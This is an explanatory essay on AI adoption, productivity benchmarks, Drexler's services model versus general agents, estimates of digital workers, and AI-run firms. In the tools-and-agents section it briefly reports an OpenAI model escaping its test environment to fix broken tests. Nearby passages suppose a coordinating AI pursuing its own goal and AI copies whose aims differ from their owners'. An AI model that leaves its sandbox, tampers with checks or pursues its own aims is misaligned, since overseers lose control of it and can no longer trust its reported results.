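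Estimates of how many firms use AI vary far more than estimates for workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data and reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, taken at around the same time, in which the figure was 69%. Carollo and colleagues attribute such differences to how the questions are worded, which firms are surveyed and how the responses are weighted. Large firms adopt AI more often, so a survey that counts every firm equally will find lower adoption than one that gives large firms more weight. According to 金融界's summary, most adopters use AI in only a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance, and fairly little in research and development.

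AI is used across most occupations, but few tasks are usually done with its help. Bick and colleagues showed almost 14,000 workers a list of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Fewer than 3% of tasks are ones for which most workers use it, and no task reaches 70%. The most common uses are reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports (61% each), while nobody reported using it to drive a truck. Less predictably, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, compared with 17% of medical secretaries.

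AI's effect on jobs has been small overall, but some groups seem to have felt it. Carollo and colleagues cite a study which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Firms seem to have hired fewer people rather than laid people off. New workers may be more vulnerable because more of their work is simple and standard, while experienced colleagues know things about the firm that nobody has written down. These occupations are a fairly small part of total employment, which helps explain why the effect barely shows in the unemployment rate.

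Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity across the economy. Carollo and colleagues think that the effect is small so far and that the recent improvement in US productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took a more positive view in March 2026, when a large upward revision to the official data seemed to show signs of gains from AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity has also grown unusually fast in the information sector, which includes software. An effect should appear there first, but the sector also includes the AI companies, whose own sales are booming. An effect of 0.2 percentage points a year would be very hard to see in any case, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from year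 to year for unrelated reasons.

### Tests built from paid work

AI looks much more capable on tests than in these figures. Two tests from late 2025 are especially relevant because they used work that professionals had already done.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The model receives the instructions and any reference files and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Another expert in the same occupation then compares it with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional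 48% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans and small video games, and took freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

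Those scores describe models several generations older than the ones on sale now, so they aren't estimates of what AI can do today. Comparing them is still useful because the two tests came out within about a month of each other, and one gave a score almost twenty times as high as the other. GDPval tasks are shorter and mostly produce the kinds of documents that language models are good at. The freelance projects are longer and more often involve video, audio and 3D design, and a single missing or corrupted file can make a project fail. In the autumn of 2025, a person could reasonably have summarized the evidence as showing that AI could do half of professional work or almost none of it, depending on the test.

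A success rate also says little about savings until the cost of checking is included. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking the AI's version takes r hours, and the AI's version is good enough with probability p. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time is

r + (1 − p)h

so using AI saves time only if p is greater than r/h. For a seven-hour task that takes one hour to check, the AI has to succeed more than 14% of the time. At 71% the expected time is about three hours, a saving of more than half. At 2.5% it is nearly eight hours, which is worse than not using AI at all. Checking can also take much longer than an hour. Reading a legal brief is quick, but making sure that every case in it exists and supports the argument may take most of a day.

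The survey data suggest that the savings are real but that people use AI for too little of their work to make much difference to GDP. People spent 6.3% of their work time using AI, on work that would have taken about 8.5% without it, a saving of roughly a quarter. If they made the same proportional saving on half of their work, they would save over 12% of all hours instead of 2%. They don't, partly because they take time to learn where AI helps and partly because much of their work is physical, confidential or done face to face. GDPval tasks also come with complete instructions and the necessary files, whereas in most jobs someone has to work out what the client wants and find the files first.

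The statistics may also miss some of what the newest systems do. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share of hours saved in Bick and colleagues' survey stayed at about 2.2%. Some of that growth probably came from customers abroad or customers won from rivals. But the highest answer available in the survey is "more than 4" hours a week, so a programmer whose agents do two weeks' work in one gives the same answer as someone who saves five hours. If most of the growth comes from a few people running many agents, it would barely show up in the survey.

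## One general system or many specialised services

A programmer whose agents run overnight and an office worker who asks a chatbot to shorten an email may be using the same model. It isn't obvious whether that is one general system or two specialised ones. People argued about which kind of AI to expect long before such models existed, and they often confused two properties that vary separately. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform, and autonomy is how long and how independently it acts towards a goal.

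| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine used for analysis | Very low: it handles one game | Low: it rates the possible moves and a person chooses |
| Trading algorithm | Low: it buys and sells a few kinds of asset | High: it makes thousands of trades without asking anyone |
| Chatbot | High: it helps with recipes, contracts and code | Low: it answers and waits |
| Long-running coding agent | High, though its tools suit it to software | High: it can work for hours and choose its own next steps |

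Generality depends mostly on the model and its training, while autonomy depends heavily on how the system is set up. A chess engine becomes more autonomous when someone lets it play its own moves, even though it has learned nothing new. A system can also be independent without working on long tasks. The trading algorithm is very independent, but it makes each decision in a fraction of a second. The coding agent may have to follow one plan through hundreds of steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

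### Garfinkel's four paths

In the interview that Lempel and colleagues published, Garfinkel suggested that generality, time horizons and independence might each increase gradually. In the "brain in a box" scenario, none of them increases until a human-like system suddenly appears. In Garfinkel's view, the classic arguments dealt at length with whether such a system would quickly make itself far more intelligent, but much less with why it would appear so suddenly.

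Garfinkel called one alternative "smooth expansion". In this scenario, AI can do more of the tasks people do each year, and individual systems become more general, until one can do everything a person can. By then it would probably be far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems would already exist.

Lempel asked whether a narrow system that was good at programming AI might cut this process short by building a general one. Garfinkel replied that science isn't a single task. Making better computer chips, for instance, involves designing the chips, planning and building the factories, and finding the materials. Intel's staff do many different kinds of mental work. If AI takes over that work a few tasks at a time, there is no single year in which science becomes automatic.

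Garfinkel borrowed the idea of another path from Eric Drexler, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. On this path, AI as a whole can do more and more, but each system stays fairly narrow. The last possibility, which Garfinkel thought was "maybe even most likely", was a mixture of systems with different levels of generality and autonomy. That path would be gradual in some way but very hard to describe.

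The "brain in a box" picture already doesn't match the years leading up to human-level AI. By late 2026 AI was a large business, and the models' strengths and weaknesses were very different from a person's. A sudden jump could still come, but it would start from a world that already had a lot of capable AI. A mixture of general systems and specialised services fits best so far, although its vagueness also makes it the hardest prediction to get wrong.

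### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI could eventually do everything people do without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task with limited resources. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation and stops. To translate very well, it might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

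The case for expecting services rests on four premises:

- Existing AI systems are narrow. In 2019, the networks that recognised faces were different from the ones that labelled whole scenes, and neither kind could play Go or translate French. Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default".
- Specialists outperform generalists. Garfinkel's example was that researchers found it easier to build separate programs that each played one Atari game well than a single program that played them all.
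- Economies reward specialisation. In a modern company, different people learn organic chemistry, finance and customer relations at the same time, because each subject has little to do with the others. Drexler saw little benefit in merging their daily work, even for a machine without human limits.
- Cautious builders can choose narrow systems. They can test each component separately, limit the information it receives, and have competing systems look for faults in its work.

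Drexler also pointed out that a machine can learn to divide its own labour. In one translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few "expert" networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts had the same design but came to specialise in different features of language during training. This example also supports the case for one general system, since all the experts were parts of a single system.

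A general agent could learn a new task, whereas a collection of specialists would seem to need somebody to build another specialist. Drexler's answer is that building services is itself a service. Suppose a tenants' group wants a system that finds illegal clauses in leases. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, train several versions and test them. After the release, more services monitor the results, review users' complaints and prepare upgrades. Each service has a limited job and needs no goal beyond it.

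The same process could improve AI itself. If AI can gradually take over every human task, that includes the tasks that make up AI research. Better research services would then produce better services of every kind, including research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried about a similar feedback loop inside one machine that rewrites itself. In Drexler's version, the loop runs through a whole industry, where people can inspect each stage.

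With thousands of services, there also has to be a way to send each request to the right one. Drexler suggests giving every task and every service a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training the system so that similar items get similar vectors. A common measure of how close a request q is to a service k is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q · k means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The measure is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

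Suppose a question about a lease has the vector (3, 4). A contract-reading service at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a photo-editing service at (4, −3) scores 0, so the question goes to the contract reader. Real vectors often have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If no service scores well, the request goes to a slower, more expensive service that adapts an existing system or trains a new one. Alibaba was already using this kind of matching to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. That is good evidence that finding a service would be feasible, but much weaker evidence that the services would work well together.

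### What general models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Within a few years the premise that AI systems are narrow was out of date.

Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, explained the change in terms of cost. Suppose companies have to train a new system from scratch for every task, at $1 trillion each. They would automate the most profitable tasks first and slowly work through the rest. Now suppose that they can train one general model for $999 billion and adapt it to any task for another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, automating n tasks costs

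- 1,000n if they train each system from scratch
- 999 + n if they adapt a general model

Automating one task costs the same whether developers train a system from scratch or adapt a general model. For 100 tasks, training a separate system from scratch for each costs $100 trillion, while adapting one general model to all of them costs about $1.1 trillion.

Barnett made up these numbers to illustrate the point, but developers now work this way. They train a large "foundation model" on a broad mixture of data, then adapt it with a small amount of further training. The high fixed cost also helps explain why so few companies make the leading models.

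Barnett thought this could make automation arrive much more suddenly than Drexler's picture implied, since a good enough general model would quickly lead to systems for almost everything. How suddenly was debatable, because models had become gradually more general from GPT-2 to GPT-4. So far, no sudden wave of automation has arrived. General models can attempt most office tasks, but generative AI saves American workers only about 2% of their hours. For most firms, adapting a model to a job evidently takes more than the further training in Barnett's example.

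The economic premise has held up only in part. People specialise partly because they learn slowly. A chemist who also wants to be an accountant has to study for years, and nobody can copy the result. A developer can train one model in both subjects and then run a million copies of it. Ngo (2019) made a related objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if the system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

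Running costs are a better reason for AI to specialise. Barnett expects firms to compress a general model once they know what they want it for, because large models cost more to run. If a smaller version costs F to make and saves d per use, it pays for itself after F/d uses. A $100,000 project that saves one cent per document breaks even after ten million documents. A big translation company might process that many in months, but a small law firm never would. Barnett expects an AI doing a chief executive's job to stay very general, because the job benefits from a wide range of abilities.

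Whether specialised systems still outperform general ones depends on what counts as specialised. A dedicated engine is still the obvious choice for chess, but for work that mostly involves reading and writing, a good specialised system is now usually a general model with further training or suitable instructions and tools.

Drexler accepted much of this in a 2023 review, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. The original report had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. Drexler had also argued that putting so many abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated, and conceded that language models had significantly weakened this argument. However, developers and users still narrowed the models to particular jobs with further training and instructions,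 and Drexler concluded that "generality facilitates specialization".

This is still a good description of AI in 2026. People use chatbots, coding tools and research assistants for particular jobs, largely as Drexler predicted. But he was largely wrong about how developers would build AI, because many of these products run on the same handful of models.

Ngo worried in 2019, though, that a fuzzy idea of AGI had been replaced by an equally fuzzy idea of a service. If a model counts as a service whenever someone gives it a limited job, almost nothing could count as evidence against Drexler's picture.

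### The cost of combining services

Ngo's main doubt was whether services could work together well enough to compete with a single system. Many tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it constantly and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. A large neural network might well contain separate parts, but training would determine what those parts did and how they communicated. Ngo expected such a network to work much better than a system in which people had to specify, or even understand, what each part did.

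Drexler thought this was the wrong way to look at the problem. Engineers start with components that work and combine them, rather than trying to cut a universal mind into pieces. A self-driving car, for example, has separate systems for vision and planning. Large organisations combine people in a similar way to achieve things that no individual could.

There is now some evidence that AI can divide up very hard problems, such as the fluid-flow problem that OpenAI's agents solved. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because a computer can check whether the pieces of a proof fit together, which it can't do for a business strategy or an essay.

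A person or an AI also has to decide which services to use and in what order, and judge whether the result is any good. If people do this, they may slow everything down. If an AI does it, Ngo argued, it will probably need a broad understanding of the world and training on long projects. It could then use the services to pursue its own goal. The coordinating system would then have the generality and autonomy that Drexler kept out of the individual services.

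By 2023 Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted, coordinate other models, and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". From the outside, Drexler's system might look much the same as a general agent that does what people want. The remaining disagreement is about internal structure. Drexler thinks a system made of separate parts with limited goals would be easier to monitor and correct, and would fail less badly. Ngo thinks powerful parts would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive.

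### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had earlier suggested that AI could be extremely useful without any autonomy. An agent calculates which action would score best and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and lets the driver choose one. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since most software already keeps calculation separate from action.

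Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement won't last, because customers will pay for autonomy. They don't really want good directions. They want to get where they are going without having to drive. People also become a bottleneck as the software improves. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and the software's part becomes k times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

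1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a person's approval takes up half the time needed to make a trade, and software does the rest. Making the software 100 times faster only makes the whole process about twice as fast. Removing the person would have doubled the speed before this improvement, but afterwards it makes the process about 100 times faster, so a firm gains more by taking people out as its software gets faster.

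Chess players went through something similar when they began competing with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and players chose among them. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes decided more and more games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings before the game.

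Trading and chess are unusually favourable examples for this argument. In trading, a delay of a fraction of a second can cost money, and a chess player finds out within hours who won. By contrast, a client may not discover for years that a contract was badly drafted, and waiting an afternoon for a lawyer to check it usually does little harm. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

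Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better whenever acting helps. For example, a system that chooses its own experiments can learn more from a hundred of them than one that has to accept whatever data it gets. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also covers some very mild kinds of action, such as choosing which examples to learn from, which is a long way from running a business unsupervised.

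Language models complicate this part of the argument. They learned a great deal by predicting existing text, and Drexler's review emphasises that they did so with little or no learning through action. Gwern replies that the text records what people did, so a model trained on it learns to imitate agents. Developers have used both methods, first training models on existing text to give them broad knowledge and then rewarding them for completing tasks.

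*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to let the tool act, since it may be the most capable resource available. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and claims that developers can't choose to make their AIs docile, because training them to be more effective also tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This tendency is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a general model safe just by giving it a narrow job. It is less of a problem for a translation system with no tools, which can do little except produce text.

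Events have mostly supported Gwern's view on autonomy. The big developers sell agents as well as chatbots, partly because users want them, and Drexler wrote in 2023 that general agents would probably be developed. Cautious builders can still choose narrow systems, as Drexler's fourth premise states, but the leading companies have mostly chosen not to.

However, Gwern's best examples are narrow systems, so they are evidence that people will pay for autonomy, but not that they need one system to do everything. The case for generality comes mainly from the cost of training. The long-running coding agent resulted from pressure towards both autonomy and generality, and either pressure could have been strong without the other.

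The services in Drexler's 2019 report include agents with limited tasks, and Drexler admitted that there was "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous general agents. He claimed that nobody would have a compelling reason to build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and that competition would give firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

Ngo disagreed about the firms, arguing that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on how another carries it out. The company's separate AI services might then merge into one system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

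## Digital workers and firms staffed by AI

Ngo feared that a company's AI services might merge into one system, but whether they have depends on what counts as one system. Suppose a million copies of one model do a tenth of all the office work in a large country, drafting contracts, chasing unpaid invoices and answering complaints for 40,000 employers. This could be one AI with an enormous workload or a million AIs with ordinary office jobs. Choosing between these descriptions requires more facts, some of which support the first and some the second.

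### One system or a million

Because the copies share parameters, they also share flaws. Suppose each of a million copies handles one case a day and gets one case in a thousand badly wrong. If the mistakes are independent, there are about 1,000 a day, and the daily total rarely falls outside 900 to 1,100. But suppose every mistake comes from the same flaw, triggered about once in a thousand days by an unusual event such as a change in tax law. Then nothing goes wrong for nearly three years, and a million cases go wrong in one day. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second pattern looks much more like a single machine breaking down.

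Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that copies of one agent could make the same mistakes in many firms at once. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Those algorithms belonged to different firms, so automated systems can fail together even when they have different owners.

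One reason to count copies of an AI as separate systems is that they can have separate instructions. One copy may negotiate for a landlord while another negotiates for the tenant. Each has its own goal and records, and neither has access to the other's. Predicting what the landlord's copy will do would start with reading its instructions. But the two copies may not be fully independent. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they suggest that a developer might profit by selling agents that are good at this.

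Ownership determines who can stop the work and who is liable for mistakes. If 40,000 employers rent the copies, each controls a small part of the workforce, though the developer may be able to withdraw the model from all of them. If a single company owns the copies and runs them from a shared memory according to one plan, they are one system for most purposes, even if the company uses ten different models.

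The law may settle part of the question. Hadfield and Koh point out that even human identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin dynasty, for example, imposed surnames so that it could tax people. A corporation with thousands of employees can sue and be sued as one party, but AI agents have no comparable legal identity. Governments could require a registered person or company to answer for each agent, although few legal systems hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Or they could make agents legal persons, with assets that a court could seize, but they would then have to decide whether to count the million copies as one person or a million.

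The right unit to consider therefore depends on the question. It is the model if the question is how a flaw would spread. It is usually the agent if the question is what goal a system is pursuing, or the team if several agents share a plan. The loss from removing a system depends on how many copies would stop together and how quickly employers could switch to a rival's model.

### Three pictures of a digital worker

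Many people avoid this problem by picturing advanced AI as an employee. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a "virtual professional", a program that can do roughly everything an educated person could do remotely through a computer. It would work a hundred times faster, finishing a year's work in less than four days, and would cost about the same or less.

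Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. This AI system would join a company as a new employee does, learn how the company works, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner argued that companies need years to reorganise their work around weaker AI systems, but already know how to take on a remote employee. If drop-in workers arrive before companies have finished adapting to the weaker systems, the economic effect could increase suddenly.

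In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy would work perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei also listed things that would hold them back, such as slow experiments, missing data and human rules.

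Cotra's picture is about ability and cost, Aschenbrenner's is about how easily a firm could use the AI, and Amodei's is about the number of AIs. All three are more concrete than "AGI", because most people know what a colleague on the other end of a video call can do. But Amodei's comparison with a country is misleading in one respect, because copies of one model, unlike a country's citizens, start out with the same knowledge and blind spots.

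### Turning chips into workers

If AI takes the form of digital workers, it should be possible to count them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, attempts a count for the tasks that AI could already do. The calculation uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time, each about three quarters of a word.

workers = tokens produced per day / tokens in one person's working day

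The first number depends on the hardware:

tokens per day = operations per day / (2 × active parameters)

A model uses its active parameters to produce each token, and each active parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for serving users, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. If GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, OpenAI could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic was similar. About 4 billion messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's business customers might add a quarter to that. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion tokens a day.

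The second number is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many tokens a day's work is worth. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take people an hour and found that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on each. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full day, which would give between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

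More recent data on chips raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Roughly half of them, or 870,000, were for serving users, compared with the 480,000 used in the earlier estimate. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled again in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, the same method would give about 50 million workers by the end of the year.

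An H100-equivalent is a rough measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by a chip's maximum speed on paper, which real workloads rarely reach. One reason is that a model handling a long document has to read back a large amount of stored data for every new token, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for this when estimating the output of all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text. They could produce only 500 million if each contained 128,000, which is common when an agent works on a large program.

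Since the formula only multiplies and divides, doubling the chips doubles the workers, and doubling the tokens in a day's work halves them. The inputs differ greatly in how uncertain they are:

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents | 1.7-fold |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 5% to 30% | 6-fold |
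| Active parameters in the model | 50 to 300 billion | 6-fold |
| Text in each request | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
| Tokens in a day's work | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |

The number of chips affects the estimate of digital workers least, although it gets the most attention. Multiplying all the ranges together would exaggerate the uncertainty because they overlap, since long requests are one reason chips fall short of their maximum speed. With short requests and the human thinking speed, the Blackwell chips alone amount to 7 billion workers, about twice the number of people employed worldwide. With long requests and 8 million tokens per working day, the same chips amount to about 5 million workers.

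A deeper problem is that token counts can overstate how much work gets done. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. By the thinking-speed measure, each employee had four full-time digital workers. It would be very surprising if Meta got anything like four extra people's work per employee, because agents spend many tokens on failed attempts, checking and drafts that nobody uses.

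Time saved is a better guide to the work AI actually does. In Bick and colleagues' survey, AI saved American workers about 2.2% of their hours. With roughly 160 million people in work, that equals the work of about 3.5 million full-time workers, for all AI companies together. By most of these estimates, the chips could supply far more, which suggests that computing power isn't the main limit on AI's effect on most jobs.

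An older method compares chips with the brain, though nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. If it performs 10¹⁵ a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are enough for only about 116,000 brains, some sixty times fewer than 7 million workers. Epoch AI gives the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.

The number of digital workers is uncertain, but it is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. In the original 2025 estimate, an hour's debugging already cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A firm would have good reason to use AI for any task it could do reliably,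 even if there were far fewer digital workers than human ones.

### Firms made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast often covers AI, argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI's main advantage over people will come from being digital. He thinks people who picture AI as a very smart assistant miss what matters most. The essay describes a firm in which AI does every job, including management. Patel is only "25% sure" that it is roughly right.

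The most obvious difference between an AI firm and a human one is that the AI firm could copy its workers. If it spent $1 billion teaching a model everything about chip design and ran a million copies, the training would cost $1,000 per copy. It could therefore afford much deeper training than any person receives. It could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

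Copying would change management too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't read every complaint or check every change to Google's software. Patel imagines an AI version of Pichai whose copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers and do both. Each copy sends what it learns to a central model, which creates more specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. Patel calls this merging and expects it to blur the boundaries between copies. The million copies in the office example would then be much closer to a single system, because a lesson learned in one office would soon reach all the others.

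AI firms can't yet do much of this. Agents can leave notes for one another, but a copy's experience changes the shared parameters only if the developer trains the model again. Combining the experience of a million copies would also be harder if they worked for different employers with confidential information.

Patel also expects employees' private interests to stop being a problem inside the firm, because every copy would work for the company's profits. This is the weakest step in the argument, because copies of one model may well share the same aims, but those needn't be the owner's. Hadfield and Koh write of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". If the shared aim were wrong, every department would have the same problem. Patel sees a version of this problem at the top of the firm, where managers would suddenly know everything while shareholders would know as little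 as they do now.

Patel expects firms staffed by AI to become much larger, perhaps to the point where people ask why there should be more than one. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market is costly, since finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing a contract all take time. A firm therefore does a job itself when organising it internally costs less than buying it. Patel expects AI to make internal organisation cheap enough for firms to grow this much.

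Hadfield and Koh explain why the old limits on firm size may not apply. People can communicate only so fast and know more than they can put into words. Most would also rather not work, so firms have to supervise them. AI agents can pass on information almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways this could make firms larger. A firm can use the data each agent produces at work to improve all the others, so the biggest firm may also improve fastest. And if skills learned in one industry carry over to others, a firm can expand into many industries at once. In a model Koh developed with two other economists, a few firms that operate in every industry can suddenly replace many specialised ones.

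But AI can also make it cheaper to use the market. Suppose a firm needs a design that costs $100 to produce. Organising the work internally adds $20, and finding and contracting with an outside supplier adds $30, so the firm does it internally. If AI cuts the internal cost to $10 and the cost of using a supplier to $5, the firm should buy the design instead. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to search for suppliers and compare prices on people's behalf, and the cost of doing this is one reason firms keep work in-house. Coase's theory therefore predicts larger firms only if internal costs fall by more than the costs of using the market, and nobody has shown that they will.

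Patel gives another reason to doubt that a single firm would take over. A firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm with no outside suppliers or rivals could go on efficiently making the wrong things for a long time.

### A model of competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn the question of firm size into mathematics. Their central distinction is between competence, which is how good workers are at tasks, and coordination, which is how well they work with one another. In their illustrative example, a firm's output per worker is

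L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y* − 1)

The symbols mean the following:

- m is the number of workers, whether people or copies of an AI.
- L is the firm's competence.
- φ (phi) is how much the firm gains from dividing up the work, set at 1.75.
- y* is the workers' average coordination.

As a firm grows, the second term rises quickly and then levels off, since there is only so much to gain from dividing up work. If y* is below 1, the last term keeps falling, because people spend more of their time in meetings and more information gets lost between them. Output per worker peaks where the proportional gain from one more worker equals the proportional loss:

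φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y*)/(1+m)

Solving for m gives the best size of the firm, m*:

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

The best firm size is 6 when coordination is 0.75, about 43 at 0.96, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no limit, because each addition makes the whole firm more productive. Doubling competence, L, doubles output at every size, so it makes a firm richer without changing its best size.

Combining workers with different skills can also raise a firm's competence, L. The example has coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, whose scores are reversed. L is the harmonic mean of the firm's average scores, which puts most of the weight on the weaker skill. A coder working alone has a competence of only 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. With no change in anyone's individual skills, output rises from 5.0 units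 per worker in a firm of six coders to 13.8 in a firm of three coders and three writers.

An AI that scores 3 at both tasks has a competence of 3, better than any of these people working alone. A team of its copies still has a competence of 3, because they are all weak at the same things. A human team with a good mix of skills can therefore beat a team of AI copies, even if the AI outscores every person on the team on a test of overall competence. The example also includes two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. They would come last on any test taken individually, as most AI benchmarks are, but they earn 2.41 in a firm, compared with 0.70 alone, because they make everyone else more productive.

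Imas and colleagues then add AI to the example in four stages. The AI can make any number of copies at a cost of 1 each. There are two markets, a large one that absorbs any amount of output at a fixed price and a small one that can absorb only a limited amount.

| Stage | AI's abilities | Best size of an AI firm | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Matches the average person working alone | About 7 copies | Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46% |
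| Supercompetent AI | Beats everyone at both tasks, but coordinates no better than before | About 7 copies | Specialists move to the small market, while coordinators work with AI and earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Has coordination above 1, but doesn't beat the best people at every task | No limit | Specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beats everyone at everything and has coordination above 1 | No limit | Specialists work in the small market, and coordinators lose their jobs |

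In the last two stages, one giant AI firm supplies the large market. The specialists who survive alongside superintelligence do so by accepting low pay. In this part of the example, people will work for any wage above 0.25, a quarter of the cost of running one AI copy, so hiring them can still make sense. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI that has only just reached the final stage, and they don't consider what happens to jobs if it keeps improving.

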